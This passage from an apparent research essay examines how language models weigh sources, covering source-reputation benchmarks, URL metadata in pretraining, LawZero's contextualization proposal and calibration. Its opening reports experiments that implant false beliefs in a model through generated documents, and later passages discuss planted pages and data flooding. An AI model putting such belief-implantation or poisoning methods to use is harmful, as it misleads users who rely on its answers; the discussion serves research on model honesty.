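Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in more realistic text. They had Claude revise the generated documents they used to implant false beliefs, to vary how credible they seemed. One version attributed the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, another to invented but believable ones, and a third to nobody in particular. The model came to believe the claims about equally in all three cases.

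Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced the model's belief somewhat on some tests, most clearly when it had to choose between detailed technical accounts of the true and false versions. But this revision also made the documents more generic, so the loss of authority may not have caused the reduction.

Other features of the documents mattered more. The researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the false story in places, supported it only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders. They then had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the story, or having them support it more directly, increased belief substantially, while making them more realistic had much less effect.

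Differences between the two studies may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the experiment with tags, each source defined about 1,000 people, and the tag always showed whether the definition was right. A university's name is much less informative in pretraining text because it appears in reliable reports, press releases, hoaxes and jokes. The tag also came at the start of every definition, whereas the source of an ordinary document may appear only at the end, too late to affect how the network predicts the earlier text.

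The comparisons also differed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared a source that was always right with one that was always wrong, whereas none of the revised documents attributed a claim to a disreputable source. This difference probably isn't the whole explanation, because explicit warnings also had little effect on belief in plausible falsehoods.

Finally, the revised documents all agreed. A model trained on tens of thousands of documents making the same claim may come to believe it regardless of the sources' reputations. A more sensitive test would use far fewer documents, or have reputable sources assert a claim and disreputable ones deny it in the same corpus.

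The results are therefore compatible. Training can teach a model to learn more from one source than another if the first is much more accurate and a constant marker distinguishes the two. Nobody has shown that ordinary pretraining has this effect when the marker is an institution's name, though web addresses added to pretraining text might be suitable markers. So we can't yet assume that a page on antiperspirants influences a model more because it carries the American Cancer Society's name.

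### What models know about sources

Models probably know which famous sources are reputable, so ignorance is unlikely to explain why reputable names made no difference in training. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, on screenshots of six news articles under the names of eight newspapers and broadcasters. They asked it whether each screenshot came from a credible, trustworthy news source. Choosing between yes and no, the model gave "yes" a probability of over 99% when the name was the *New York Times* and about 1% when it was the *National Enquirer*.

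The model's ranking of eight news outlets correlated at 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that assesses news sources. With so few outlets, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. The model also made mistakes, such as ranking the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, which has the higher professional rating.

Liao and Cao also varied the articles, giving some well-sourced facts and others warning signs. The outlet's name affected the answer about 1.8 times as much as the content did. They regard this as a failure to attend to evidence, but their question was about the source, and a good newspaper can publish a weak article and still be a good newspaper.

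### Acting on that knowledge

Knowing that a source is poor doesn't stop a model from repeating it. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, generated documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times*, Reddit and a fan fiction site. Because the subjects were fictional, the models could only learn about them from the documents. Each document had a web address, and the instructions told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. These are some of the error rates:

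| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only fan fiction gives an answer | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Follow Britannica when fan fiction contradicts it | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Keep fan fiction out of a summary that also uses Britannica | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always preferred the encyclopedia to a story, but it almost always believed the story when it had no other source. It could rank the two sources, but it didn't recognize that the story deserved hardly any weight. A claim in fan fiction should have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so a reader with no other source would still not have an answer.

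Every model could identify the better sources when asked separately. In one case, Gemini noted in its reasoning that fan fiction was not a factual source, then wrote a summary that named a grant programme mentioned only in the fan fiction. In another test, two news articles differed on whether Colin Powell had worn a yellow or a pink shirt. Gemini wrote that the Reuters article was more trustworthy, but still answered that it didn't know.

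Models that reasoned before answering generally did better, especially at resolving contradictions. Larger models often did no better than smaller ones in the same family. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well make fewer mistakes.

### Poor estimates and unused estimates

A model may fail to follow the better source because it has misjudged the sources or because it doesn't act on its judgement of them. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, introduced Learn2Discern, a benchmark that helps distinguish these causes. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a particular news site had given an answer, and asked again. The site's supposed answer was either correct or too high or too low by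 a factor of two or three. They used 132 real news sites, half with high reliability ratings and half with low ones, and each half included popular and obscure sites.

A model that weighed sources well would change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the models did little better than chance at this. A site's popularity affected their answers about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true answers and away from false ones, but they were no better at favouring reliable sites.

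In some trials, the researchers had models rate a site's reliability before reconsidering their answers. The size of the change then correlated at 0.46 with the model's own rating, but at only 0.089 with the site's actual reliability. These models did use their ratings to some extent, but the ratings were poor.

This seems to contradict Ahdritz and Kleiman, whose models made good estimates but failed to use them. The choice of sources probably explains much of the difference. An encyclopedia is easy to tell from fan fiction, but many of the 132 news sites were obscure, and a model may have read little about them. Stating a rating first may also have led models to use an estimate they would otherwise have ignored. If so, a model may know that the American Cancer Society is reliable and fail to act on it, but have no idea which of two little-known health sites is better.

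The benchmark may be slightly unfair to the models. Its ratings describe how reliable a site is as a news source, which may be weak evidence that the site's figures for public opinion in 1973 are accurate. Still, when Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 American users of language models, most agreed that a model should change its answer more when the source is more reliable.

### Kinds of source and repeated text

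Models also prefer some kinds of source to others, even when the particular source is unfamiliar. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact about a fictional person, place or organization. They attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users, and measured how the attributions changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with higher circulations.

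Models' direct answers about which source was more credible did not always predict this behaviour. Of 195 combinations of a model and a pair of sources, direct questions produced a stronger preference in the same direction in 139 cases and a preference in the opposite direction in 38.

Repetition could overcome the preference for government agencies. The researchers put a government agency's table against conflicting information from social media in three ways:

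| What supports the social media version | Shift towards it |
|---|---|
| One user's table, printed twice | 30 points |
| Two users, each with an identical table | 34 points |
| Two users, named above a single table | 6 points |

Printing the same table again had a large effect on the models and naming a second independent user had a small one, although only the second user is further evidence. Telling the models that repetition shouldn't influence them helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% in one small model with further training and an instruction to consider credibility. Reading a text is different from being trained on it, so these results don't show that repetition affects training in the same way. But a model that searches the web could easily find several copies of one rumour in its results.

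### Stated reliability and Bayes' rule

When a prompt states how accurate a source is, we can calculate how much weight a model should give that source. Suppose a source is right with probability $r$ on questions with four options, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. The likelihood ratio for the option it chooses is $3r/(1-r)$, by the same formula as for web pages with several possible errors.

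A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing, and its ratio is 1. At 95% the ratio is 57. At 5% it is about 0.16, so the reader should be less inclined to pick an option if the source chose it.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared two small reasoning models with Bayes' rule by sampling each model's answers hundreds of times with and without a source's suggestion. Under the rule, raising the source's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the suggestion's effect on the odds by 361. It multiplied the effect by about 4.3 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 1.5 in Gemma 4 E2B.

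Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the source was supposedly guessing or never right. They could follow a direct statement that an option was wrong, but they didn't infer that a source that was never right must have suggested a wrong answer. A suggestion from the user's dog raised the odds of the suggested answer at least sevenfold, and one model's reasoning included the line "I must trust the Dog's intuition." Even a suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the odds of that answer by about half on average.

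Some larger models pay more attention to stated accuracy. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, first recorded which multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly. They then told it that a source had chosen a particular wrong option, and measured how often it switched to that option:

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
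| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

A model that is unsure of its answer should often switch to the answer of a source that is right 90% of the time. We can't say how often the models should have switched without knowing how confident they were in their first answers. But Qwen switched about as often whatever the source's stated accuracy, so the number can't have had much effect on its answers. GPT-5.4 may have ignored the number too, or it may have been confident enough in its first answers for the number to make little difference.

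Labels without numbers also had different effects. The models switched 41.1% of the time when "a subject expert" had chosen the wrong option, but 12.5% when "most people" had. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them more suggestible.

A record of past successes seems to have more consistent effects. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a log of river forecasts by two fictional villagers, one right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Each forecast had two possible outcomes. If both are equally likely beforehand, a reader who takes the records at face value should be 90% confident in a new forecast from the better villager and 50% confident in one from the other, a difference of 40 percentage points. In the models' ratings, this difference ranged from 15.5 to 41.1 points.

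The models also used the forecasters' records to judge claims on other subjects. Five of them gave 18 to 30 points more credence to the better forecaster's claims about hidden natural causes, such as that conditions in the goat pens were causing a fever. The record had very little effect on their credence in claims about spirits. Forecasting a river well is at most modest evidence that someone knows what causes fevers, for the same reason that checking an encyclopedia's statements about arches can't establish that its dates are right. By that standard, the models gave the record too much weight when judging claims about natural causes.

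### Reason or habit

A model's learned preference for a source could be the kind of positive reason that reductionists require, or a habit that happens to favour reliable sources, as when a shopper buys a good brand because the packaging is familiar. One way to tell is to change the evidence about the source's reliability and see whether the preference changes too.

The preference for tagged sources passes this test to some extent. It grew as the tag predicted accuracy better, and it was absent when the tag did not predict accuracy. A hearer who followed Hume's advice to observe how often reports match the facts would behave the same way. *Out-of-Context Abduction* interprets the effect as a kind of inference, in which the model uses what a source said, and what turned out to follow, as evidence of the source's reliability.

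The evidence on whether models weigh what they read by its reliability is mixed. The models in Guan's study made sensible use of a villager's record. Gemma 4 31B and Claude responded to a source's stated accuracy, but other models barely did. Printing the same table twice also had an effect, but this seems much more like habit than a judgment about reliability.

Another of Guan's experiments also suggests habit. It used grand-sounding New Age statements that a previous study had designed to be meaningless. People found them more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual leader, but the models mostly rated them the other way round. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, still without meaning, most of the models favoured the scientist. The models' ratings seem to have depended on who would normally say such a thing, which is useful for predicting text but a poor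 guide to who is right.

Even the preference for tagged sources does not meet the strict requirement that reasons must not rest on testimony. In the experiment, the questions and answers served as observed facts. In a real corpus, only other documents could serve as those facts, so a source would seem reliable if its claims helped to predict what the other documents said. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way. If most pages said that trapped toxins cause breast cancer, a deodorant seller could seem more reliable than the American Cancer Society.

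Fricker's version of reductionism allows such comparisons, but it also requires believers to be able to defend their beliefs, and a model may not keep the information it would need to do so. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a probe on a model's activations as it answered a question about an alias, to detect which tag had introduced that alias. The probe failed in the standard version of the experiment, though it succeeded when the alias came before the tag. A failed probe is only modest evidence, but it suggests that the source affected what the model learned without leaving a record the model could use.

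This doesn't matter to a reliabilist, as long as the sources the model favours are accurate. An internalist would want the source's reliability to be available to the model as a reason. A chat model can provide one by citing the American Cancer Society when someone asks why it rejects the antiperspirant rumour. But the citation doesn't show that the Society's reliability influenced the model's rejection of the rumour.

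## Source labels and the record of who said what

A model has grounds to cite the American Cancer Society only if its training connected the Society's name with what the Society wrote. Ordinary pretraining makes this connection hard to learn. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, note that developers usually discard a page's address, author and date before training, so the model sees only the words on the page.

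A text's provenance is where it came from, including its author, publisher, date and copying history. It differs from reliability, which is how closely a source's assertions depend on whether they are true. Knowing who published a page helps a reader judge its claims only if the reader also knows something about that publisher.

Suppose half of the pages on a subject belong to a charity and half to a shop. A charity page asserts a certain claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.08 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 10. A shop page asserts it with probability 0.4 either way, a ratio of 1. For a reader who can't tell which kind of page made the claim, the ratio is

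$$\frac{(0.8+0.4)/2}{(0.08+0.4)/2} = \frac{0.6}{0.24} = 2.5.$$

If the claim had a prior probability of 10%, the reader should end up with these probabilities:

| What the reader knows about the page | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 22% |
| The publisher's name, but nothing about that publisher | 2.5 | 22% |
| It is the charity's, and how reliable the charity is | 10 | 53% |
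| It is the shop's, and how reliable the shop is | 1 | 10% |

A record of which pages copied which is useful even when the reader doesn't know how reliable the pages are. If it shows that one page reprinted another without checking it, the reader can count the two as one report.

### Labels in pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies mixed with junk text, then asked for facts from the biographies. The junk reduced how much the models learned, but putting a special token before each biography, a very simple label, recovered much of the loss. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that web addresses might do the same in ordinary pretraining. However, the junk was useless text that did not contradict the biographies, so the models never had to choose which text to believe.

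Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained models on real web pages. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens had the same average score on ten benchmarks as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

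TruthfulQA, one of the ten benchmarks, tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. Site names raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5. But the ordinary model trained on 80 billion more tokens scored 37.8, so the names may simply have helped the model learn more from the same text. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found a larger saving in training text when they used full web addresses as labels. Their labelled model, with 1.5 billion weights, needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but the advantage appeared only when five worked examples preceded each test question. With the examples, the final averages were 47.8 for the labelled model and 46.7 for the ordinary one. Without them, the averages were 46.9 and 46.7. A large saving in text can therefore correspond to a difference of about one point in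 the final score. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' method, possibly because they used different data, models and test software.

In the same study, labels for quality and topic did not help. The quality label was a classifier's rating of how educational a page was, rounded to a whole number, and the topic label placed a page in one of 576 combinations of topic and format. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that these labels had been too coarse. When they gave the quality rating in steps of a tenth, the model again needed 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. With freely worded descriptions of topic and format, it needed 80 billion. The coarse quality rating did help when it came after the document and the model had to predict it.

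Labels can also make a model worse at interpreting text that lacks them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on strings of symbols from artificial grammars. Five choices between two sets of rules determined the grammar of each string, and a label could show some or all of the choices. The labels appeared on only half of the training strings. The researchers then gave each model the opening of an unlabelled string and measured how often it completed the string grammatically:

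| Symbols in the opening | No labels in training | Labels showing three choices | Labels showing all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

After five symbols, a probe could hardly detect which grammar the string came from in the models trained with fuller labels, but it could in the model trained without them. The models with fuller labels had apparently relied on them and not learned to recognize a grammar from a few symbols. This may be why addresses helped on ordinary benchmarks only when worked examples made the prompt longer. Users' questions are often short and carry no label, so a chat model could have the same difficulty unless later training corrected it.

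### Trust or better grouping

Gao and colleagues suggest that a model might learn more from labelled text because it learns which sources to trust, or because the labels help it sort documents into groups. For instance, a reader can benefit from knowing that a page is a film review without knowing whether the reviewer is any good.

Replacing each site's name with a random string of characters left the average score unchanged at 56.7. This shows only that the model didn't need the meaning of the names. It doesn't rule out trust, because although a random string has no reputation, a model could learn during training that documents with a certain string tend to be accurate. The models that Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained did something similar with random tags.

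Other results are better evidence for grouping. Labels that described a document's topic, such as "technology leader biography", scored 56.6, although they don't identify the source and give little indication of accuracy. The benefit also shrank when Gao and colleagues kept only the names of sites with more than about 100 documents. A model has little chance to learn how reliable a rarer site is, but it could still use the name to connect the site's few pages.

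In *Beyond URLs*, adding five new tokens that carried no information about the document raised the average from 46.7 to 47.1, so part of the benefit may not require labels. But the network's attention to those tokens came to reflect the document's quality, which suggests that models may sort text by quality without being told to. The paper also points out that the last part of a web address often summarizes the page, which makes the page easier to predict regardless of who wrote it.

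The best evidence that models learn something about accuracy comes from putting web addresses before test questions. On one set of common-sense questions, the model that Gao and colleagues trained scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 54.7% with no address. The model had evidently learned that different sites carry different kinds of answer. It seems to have learned to write as each site would rather than to believe the better sites, because if it believed them, it should presumably have done nearly as well without the address.

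These experiments therefore favour grouping, but they don't rule out some trust. A direct test would train a model on text in which reliable and unreliable sites contradict each other, then ask it about the disputed claims without any source label. General benchmarks can't show which side a model would take.

Labels could still help a model report where it learned something. *Beyond URLs* mentions a method from Khalifa and colleagues (2024), who added document identifiers in a short stage after pretraining so that a model could cite its training documents. An accurate citation would let a user find the source of a claim, though that source might be wrong.

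### How contextualization works

Putting a page's web address before its text does not change the text. A sentence such as "Antiperspirants cause breast cancer" is still a plain statement, and training still rewards the model for predicting it. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes to change both the text and the reward. Its planned system, the Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true, without having goals of its own.

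In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that text shows what people chose to say about the world. Even when a statement is false, it is true that a certain source made it at a certain time. For example, it is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, although it does not. They use the term "contextualization" for rewriting training data as statements about who said what, and when.

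Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out how the system should treat a text:

1. A program converts the text into records. If a record contains a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement, it takes a factual form. Otherwise it takes the form "source S asserted X", with the place and date. This second form is the default, and it covers claims in scientific papers as well as posts on social media.
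2. When a record has the form "S asserted X", a component called the Explainer proposes statements that might explain it. One of them must be X itself, written in the factual form as a hypothesis. Others might concern the speaker's motives or whom the speaker had been listening to.
3. A neural network, the Predictor, estimates how probable each of these statements is. Its training target is the set of probabilities that Bayes' theorem would give from all the records.
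4. A user asks about X in the factual form, without naming a speaker. The answer is a probability that X is true, rather than a prediction of what someone would say about X.

If $D_n$ stands for the $n$ records and $P_0$ for the probabilities before any records, the target for a statement $y$ in a context $x$ is

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

$P_0$ is meant to favour theories with short descriptions and otherwise to be neutral. The truth of X is what statisticians call a latent variable, meaning one that the data never show directly. It affects the data because people may be more likely to assert X if it is true:

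$$P(S \text{ asserts } X) = P(S \text{ asserts } X \mid X)\,P(X) + P(S \text{ asserts } X \mid \neg X)\,P(\neg X).$$

A source's likelihood ratio for X is the probability that it would assert X if X were true, divided by the probability that it would assert X if X were false. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to use the names, places and dates in the records to learn how reliable different sources are. This resembles Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates true answers and error rates together, but the system can consider a much wider range of explanations for why a source said what it did.

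### The flat-Earth example

Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". If 90% of the sentences about the Earth's shape then said it was flat, an ordinary model would learn to match that frequency, and every further copy would raise it.

Contextualizing a corpus keeps the number of documents the same but changes what they state. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a record that the Flat Earth Society stated in its list of frequently asked questions in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The record is true, but the claim inside it is only a hypothesis that fits badly with the rest of the data. In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Bengio said a better explanation is that people with false beliefs have formed a group for psychological and cultural reasons.

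Some invented numbers show how the two explanations compete. Suppose that measurements and other records leave a one-in-a-million probability that the Earth is flat. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that a group exists that would flood the web with the claim whatever the Earth's shape. The limit for planted pages then caps the flood's likelihood ratio at $1/0.05$, or 20. The probability that the Earth is flat can therefore rise to at most about one in 50,000, whether the flood consists of a thousand pages or a billion. If a flood would hardly ever happen without such a group, the probability that the group exists rises from 5% to almost 100%. The pages are therefore much stronger evidence that the group exists than that the Earth is flat.

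The flat Earth is an easy case because so many measurements count against it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, objected that current models already reject most conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed that they do when they identify something as a conspiracy theory and are not role-playing a believer. He thought errors that most people share, such as the biases that lead to discrimination, were the more serious problem.

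The antiperspirant rumour is harder to judge than the flat Earth claim because the model would have far fewer measurements to check it against. Most of the relevant records would have the form "these researchers reported no link", so the answer would depend on how much the model had learned to trust such reports. Contextualization could still help by preserving the fact that many pages cite the same study or repeat the same story about trapped toxins, but only where the pages, or something else in the corpus, revealed the connection.

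### From requirements to a working system

Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve but do not supply a finished algorithm. An algorithm would have to find out who wrote an anonymous post and when. It would also have to handle claims inside other claims, as when a blog says a newspaper reported that a doctor had warned of a risk. Recording only the blog would leave out the doctor, while recording only the doctor would hide the possibility that the blog made the warning up.

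Somebody also has to decide which statements should get the factual form. Bengio and colleagues allow designers to give it to some scientific statements, such as "The Earth orbits the Sun", which is certainly true but not obviously a direct measurement, a computation or a proof. Designers could make mistakes about less settled questions. In the interview, Bengio said that a small percentage of errors should make little difference. He also suggested that scientific observations might need their own form, since an instrument can be noisy and an experimenter can cheat.

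Deliberate attacks are another difficulty. A planted page would enter the records as something a source said, and its claim would have to compete with other explanations. This should help against a few hundred false pages about a well-documented subject, but it doesn't protect a system if attackers have influenced most of its data or the contextualizing program itself. Bengio and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

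Rewriting the text may not be enough by itself. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, warning notices and reputable names made little difference to how deeply ordinary training implanted plausible falsehoods. A model trained only to predict the next word in "the blog asserted that antiperspirants cause cancer" might likewise absorb the claim along with the attribution.

The proposal could in principle address this problem, because it changes the training objective as well as the text. The Predictor has to estimate separately whether S asserted X and whether X is true. Bengio and colleagues would also train it from scratch, rather than start with a language model that had already learned to imitate people. In the interview, Bengio described cheaper experiments on models with fewer than 10 billion weights, or on existing models given further training. One useful experiment would be to repeat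 the test with warning notices under the new objective.

### What people would call true

Even with a separate variable for the truth of X, the model might give that variable the wrong meaning. In much of history, medicine and politics, the data never show directly whether X is true. The variable could therefore represent something else that explains the same records, such as whether most people would call X true. Researchers call the wider problem eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it believes when its training data mostly show what people say.

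A claim's popularity often explains very well why people write it. If people repeat the antiperspirant rumour because their friends believe it, its popularity predicts their posts better than its truth does. A model that confused popularity with truth would report the rumour as probable in the factual form, and its users would have no sign of the error.

Bengio and colleagues reply that facts explain more than opinions do. Human beliefs usually have causes in the world, and a single fact about a chemical compound can explain both measurements and what people write about the compound in many separate contexts. A variable with a distorted meaning might fit some of these records, but it should fit fewer of them and need a longer description. The same words appear in the factual hypothesis and in the claims, which gives the model a reason to use one meaning for both. Bengio and colleagues present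 this argument as a set of assumptions that need testing. Their proposed tests include checking whether answers survive translation and paraphrase, and comparing answers about "X" with answers about "S asserted X".

The reply is convincing for the melting point of salt, because the true figure explains instrument readings that no rumour would produce, but it is less convincing for subjects with few measurements. A rumour can also explain posts in several languages, since people translate rumours. To learn the difference between truth and popularity, a model needs cases where the true claim is not the popular one and something other than opinion shows which claim is true.

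Cases where factual records contradict popular opinion may be rare. Suppose popular opinion is right about 950 of 1,000 claims, and the records settle 100 of the 1,000, chosen without regard to what people think. We would expect opinion to be wrong about only five of the settled claims. The other 95 would fit "X is true" and "most people would call X true" equally well. Five clear exceptions might be enough for a model that prefers simple explanations to distinguish the two, but there would be none on a subject with no factual records.

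Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, accepted part of the objection. He said that, in the worst case, the model might output only the truths that humans would recognize as deducible and omit others it had learned. He argued that its confident answers would still be trustworthy, given enough data and computing power. Asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, he named drift in the meaning of the latent statements, which he said he could not completely rule out.

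He suggested checking for drift by comparing the system's use of the statements with an ordinary language model's. This would catch a system that had started to use "cancer" to mean something else. It would be much worse at catching one that used "true" to mean "what people call true", because an ordinary model also learned the word from what people write. A better test would use claims that most people get wrong and that someone has since measured.

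### Anchoring claims in distant fields

A developer can most safely put statements in factual form when they come from mathematics and computing, but people most need help deciding whom to believe on other subjects. Wiblin pressed this point in the 80,000 Hours interview and asked whether verified facts in the hard sciences would carry over to psychology or geopolitics.

Bengio answered that the verified facts mainly teach the model how to state that something is so, as distinct from stating that somebody said it. Whether a theorem is true hardly matters to psychology, but the model can use the form of statement it learns there to make claims about people. He said the system needs some verified facts, because without them it would have no language in which users could ask for its beliefs.

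A model can learn from theorems what factual statements look like, but theorems are no evidence about whether historians or health bloggers tell the truth. To estimate that, the model needs some verified answers about history and health, or an assumption that the sources do better than chance. Agreement between hypotheses can help, as Bengio said, since a good explanation has to fit with everything else the model has reason to believe, though false claims can also be consistent with each other.

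The factual form might also generalize badly to other subjects. If nearly all of a model's factual records are proofs and program outputs, it could learn that the form is for things that follow from rules. It would then have learned little about what the form should mean in "the minister resigned because of the scandal". Bengio and colleagues reply that step 2 prevents this, because for every claim about a minister, the model has to estimate the probability of the same statement in factual form. This gives the model practice in every subject, but no answers to check its estimates against.

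Bengio expects the system's failures to show up as low confidence. If the data contained too little information about a subject, the system would give probabilities far from 0 and 1, and a user would know not to rely on them. This is plausible when evidence is thin or sources visibly disagree, but less so when sources make the same mistake, because the records then look just as they would if the claim were well established.

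The mathematical argument doesn't remove this worry. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computation, the Predictor will rarely be confident where the ideal probabilities $P_n$ are not. But they acknowledge that $P_n$ can be wrong if the records or starting probabilities it depends on are poor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) similarly describes the safety argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and offers no absolute guarantee.

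### Contextualization and the two theses about testimony

With contextualization, the model learns from a page only that someone made a claim, which is where reductionists think a hearer should start. Shogenji's hearer starts in much the same way, from the fact that people said a train came from Maine. The model then has to use its other evidence to infer whether the claim is true. Under Presumptive Right, by contrast, the assertion would entitle the model to believe the claim unless something counted against it.

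Strict reductionists demand reasons that do not rest on testimony, and the scheme still does not fully meet that demand. A model could check a proof or rerun a program for itself, but a measurement reaches it as a record that someone else has classified as factual. The model also relies on the contextualizing program's record of who said what, because it can't check most of the names and dates attached to people's claims. If a page carries a forged byline, the record "S asserted X" may be false.

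Developers could reduce this dependence by comparing a sample of the records with the original pages and looking for independent evidence of authorship. They would then have good reasons to trust the records, but the model would be relying on the developers to have checked them, as the young children Goldberg describes rely on their parents.

The scheme also has something in common with non-reductionism. The argument that facts explain what people write depends on the premise that people's beliefs generally have causes in the world. This is close to Reid's premise that people naturally tend to speak the truth, though his is about honesty rather than whether beliefs respond to the facts. The scheme's conclusion is weaker than Reid's. An assertion can count as evidence, but its weight depends on the source and may be zero for some sources.

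The two theses disagree about whether the model may simply believe an undisputed claim, such as a single local website's statement that a bridge opened in 1874. A contextualized model would instead give the claim a probability. If it had learned that sites of this kind get about 90% of dates right, and had no other information about the bridge, it should give 1874 a probability of about 90%. If it had learned nothing about such sites, its answer would depend on $P_0$, which includes how likely a speaker is to tell the truth before there is any evidence. Whoever chose $P_0$ would then have to decide how much to trust speakers by default, which is the question that divides reductionists from non-reductionists.

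## Calibrated uncertainty about learned claims

A model that gives 90% probability to each of many dates from local history sites is calibrated about them if 90% of the dates are right. More generally, let $c$ be the model's confidence in a claim, and let $y$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The model is calibrated on a set of claims if, for every level of confidence $p$ that it uses,

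$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p.$$

A model can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the individual claims. Suppose a test has 100 statements, half of them true. A model that gives every statement a 50% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone tell which statements are true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the similar example of a forecaster who predicts the annual average chance of rain every day.

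The Brier score penalizes this lack of information as well as miscalibration. It is the average squared distance between confidence and truth, so lower is better:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Three models might do as follows on the 100 statements:

| Model's answers | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every statement | Yes | 0.25 |
| 90% for 50 statements, of which 45 are true, and 10% for the rest, of which 5 are true | Yes | 0.09 |
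| 100% and 0% for the same two groups | No | 0.10 |

A model can't lower its expected penalty by exaggerating its confidence. If it thinks a claim has probability $q$ and reports confidence $c$, its expected penalty is $q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2$, which is lowest at $c = q$. But a low penalty doesn't prove calibration, since the overconfident model in the last row has a much lower penalty than the calibrated one in the first.

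ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to compare 15 models on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence gives an expected score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, despite answering only 70.5% correctly to Gemini's 82.7%. The volunteer must have been better at indicating which answers were doubtful.

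### Calibration to the corpus and to the world

A model that accurately predicts what people write can still be badly calibrated about what is true. Pretraining rewards a model for matching its corpus, so if 70% of the texts on a yes-or-no question repeat a falsehood, the model will tend to give the falsehood a probability of 70%. This predicts the next text well, but as a forecast of the truth it has a Brier score of $0.7^2 = 0.49$, where lower is better. Answering 50% would score 0.25.

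One such mistake doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated about the world, because a calibrated model is wrong about 30% of the claims to which it assigns a 70% probability. To test its calibration, we would have to check whether the majority is right 70% of the time across all the questions on which 70% of texts agree. Pretraining doesn't ensure this. If ten independent texts, each 70% likely to be right, split seven to three on a question with even prior odds, the majority answer has a 97% probability of being right, so a model that reported 70% would be underconfident. But if the texts copied one another, 70% could be much too high.

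Developers could measure how often the majority view in the corpus is right and adjust the model's confidence to match. If they checked a sample of health questions and found that a view held by 70% of sources was right only 55% of the time, they could have the model report 55% confidence on similar questions. This requires verified answers, which are hard to get on subjects where most of the corpus is opinion.

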